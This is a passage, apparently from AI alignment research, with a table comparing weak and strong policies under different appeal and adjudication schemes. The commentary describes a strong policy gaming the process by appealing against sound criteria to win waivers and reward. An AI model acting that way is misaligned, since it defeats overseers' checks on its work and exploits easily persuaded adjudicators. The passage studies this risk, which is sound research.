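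| Policy | Wrong criteria | Refuse every appeal | Careful adjudicators | Easily persuaded adjudicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9% | 36 | 13 | 63 |
| Strong, with gaming | 28% | 112 | 18 | 58 |
| Strong | 70% | 280 | 31 | 48 |

Refusing every appeal is better than relying on easily persuaded adjudicators for the weak policy, but it does much more damage for both strong policies. If waivers earn reward, though, a strong policy may appeal against sound criteria instead of learning to meet them. More of its disputes would then involve sound criteria, and relying on easily persuaded adjudicators could again be worse than refusing every appeal.
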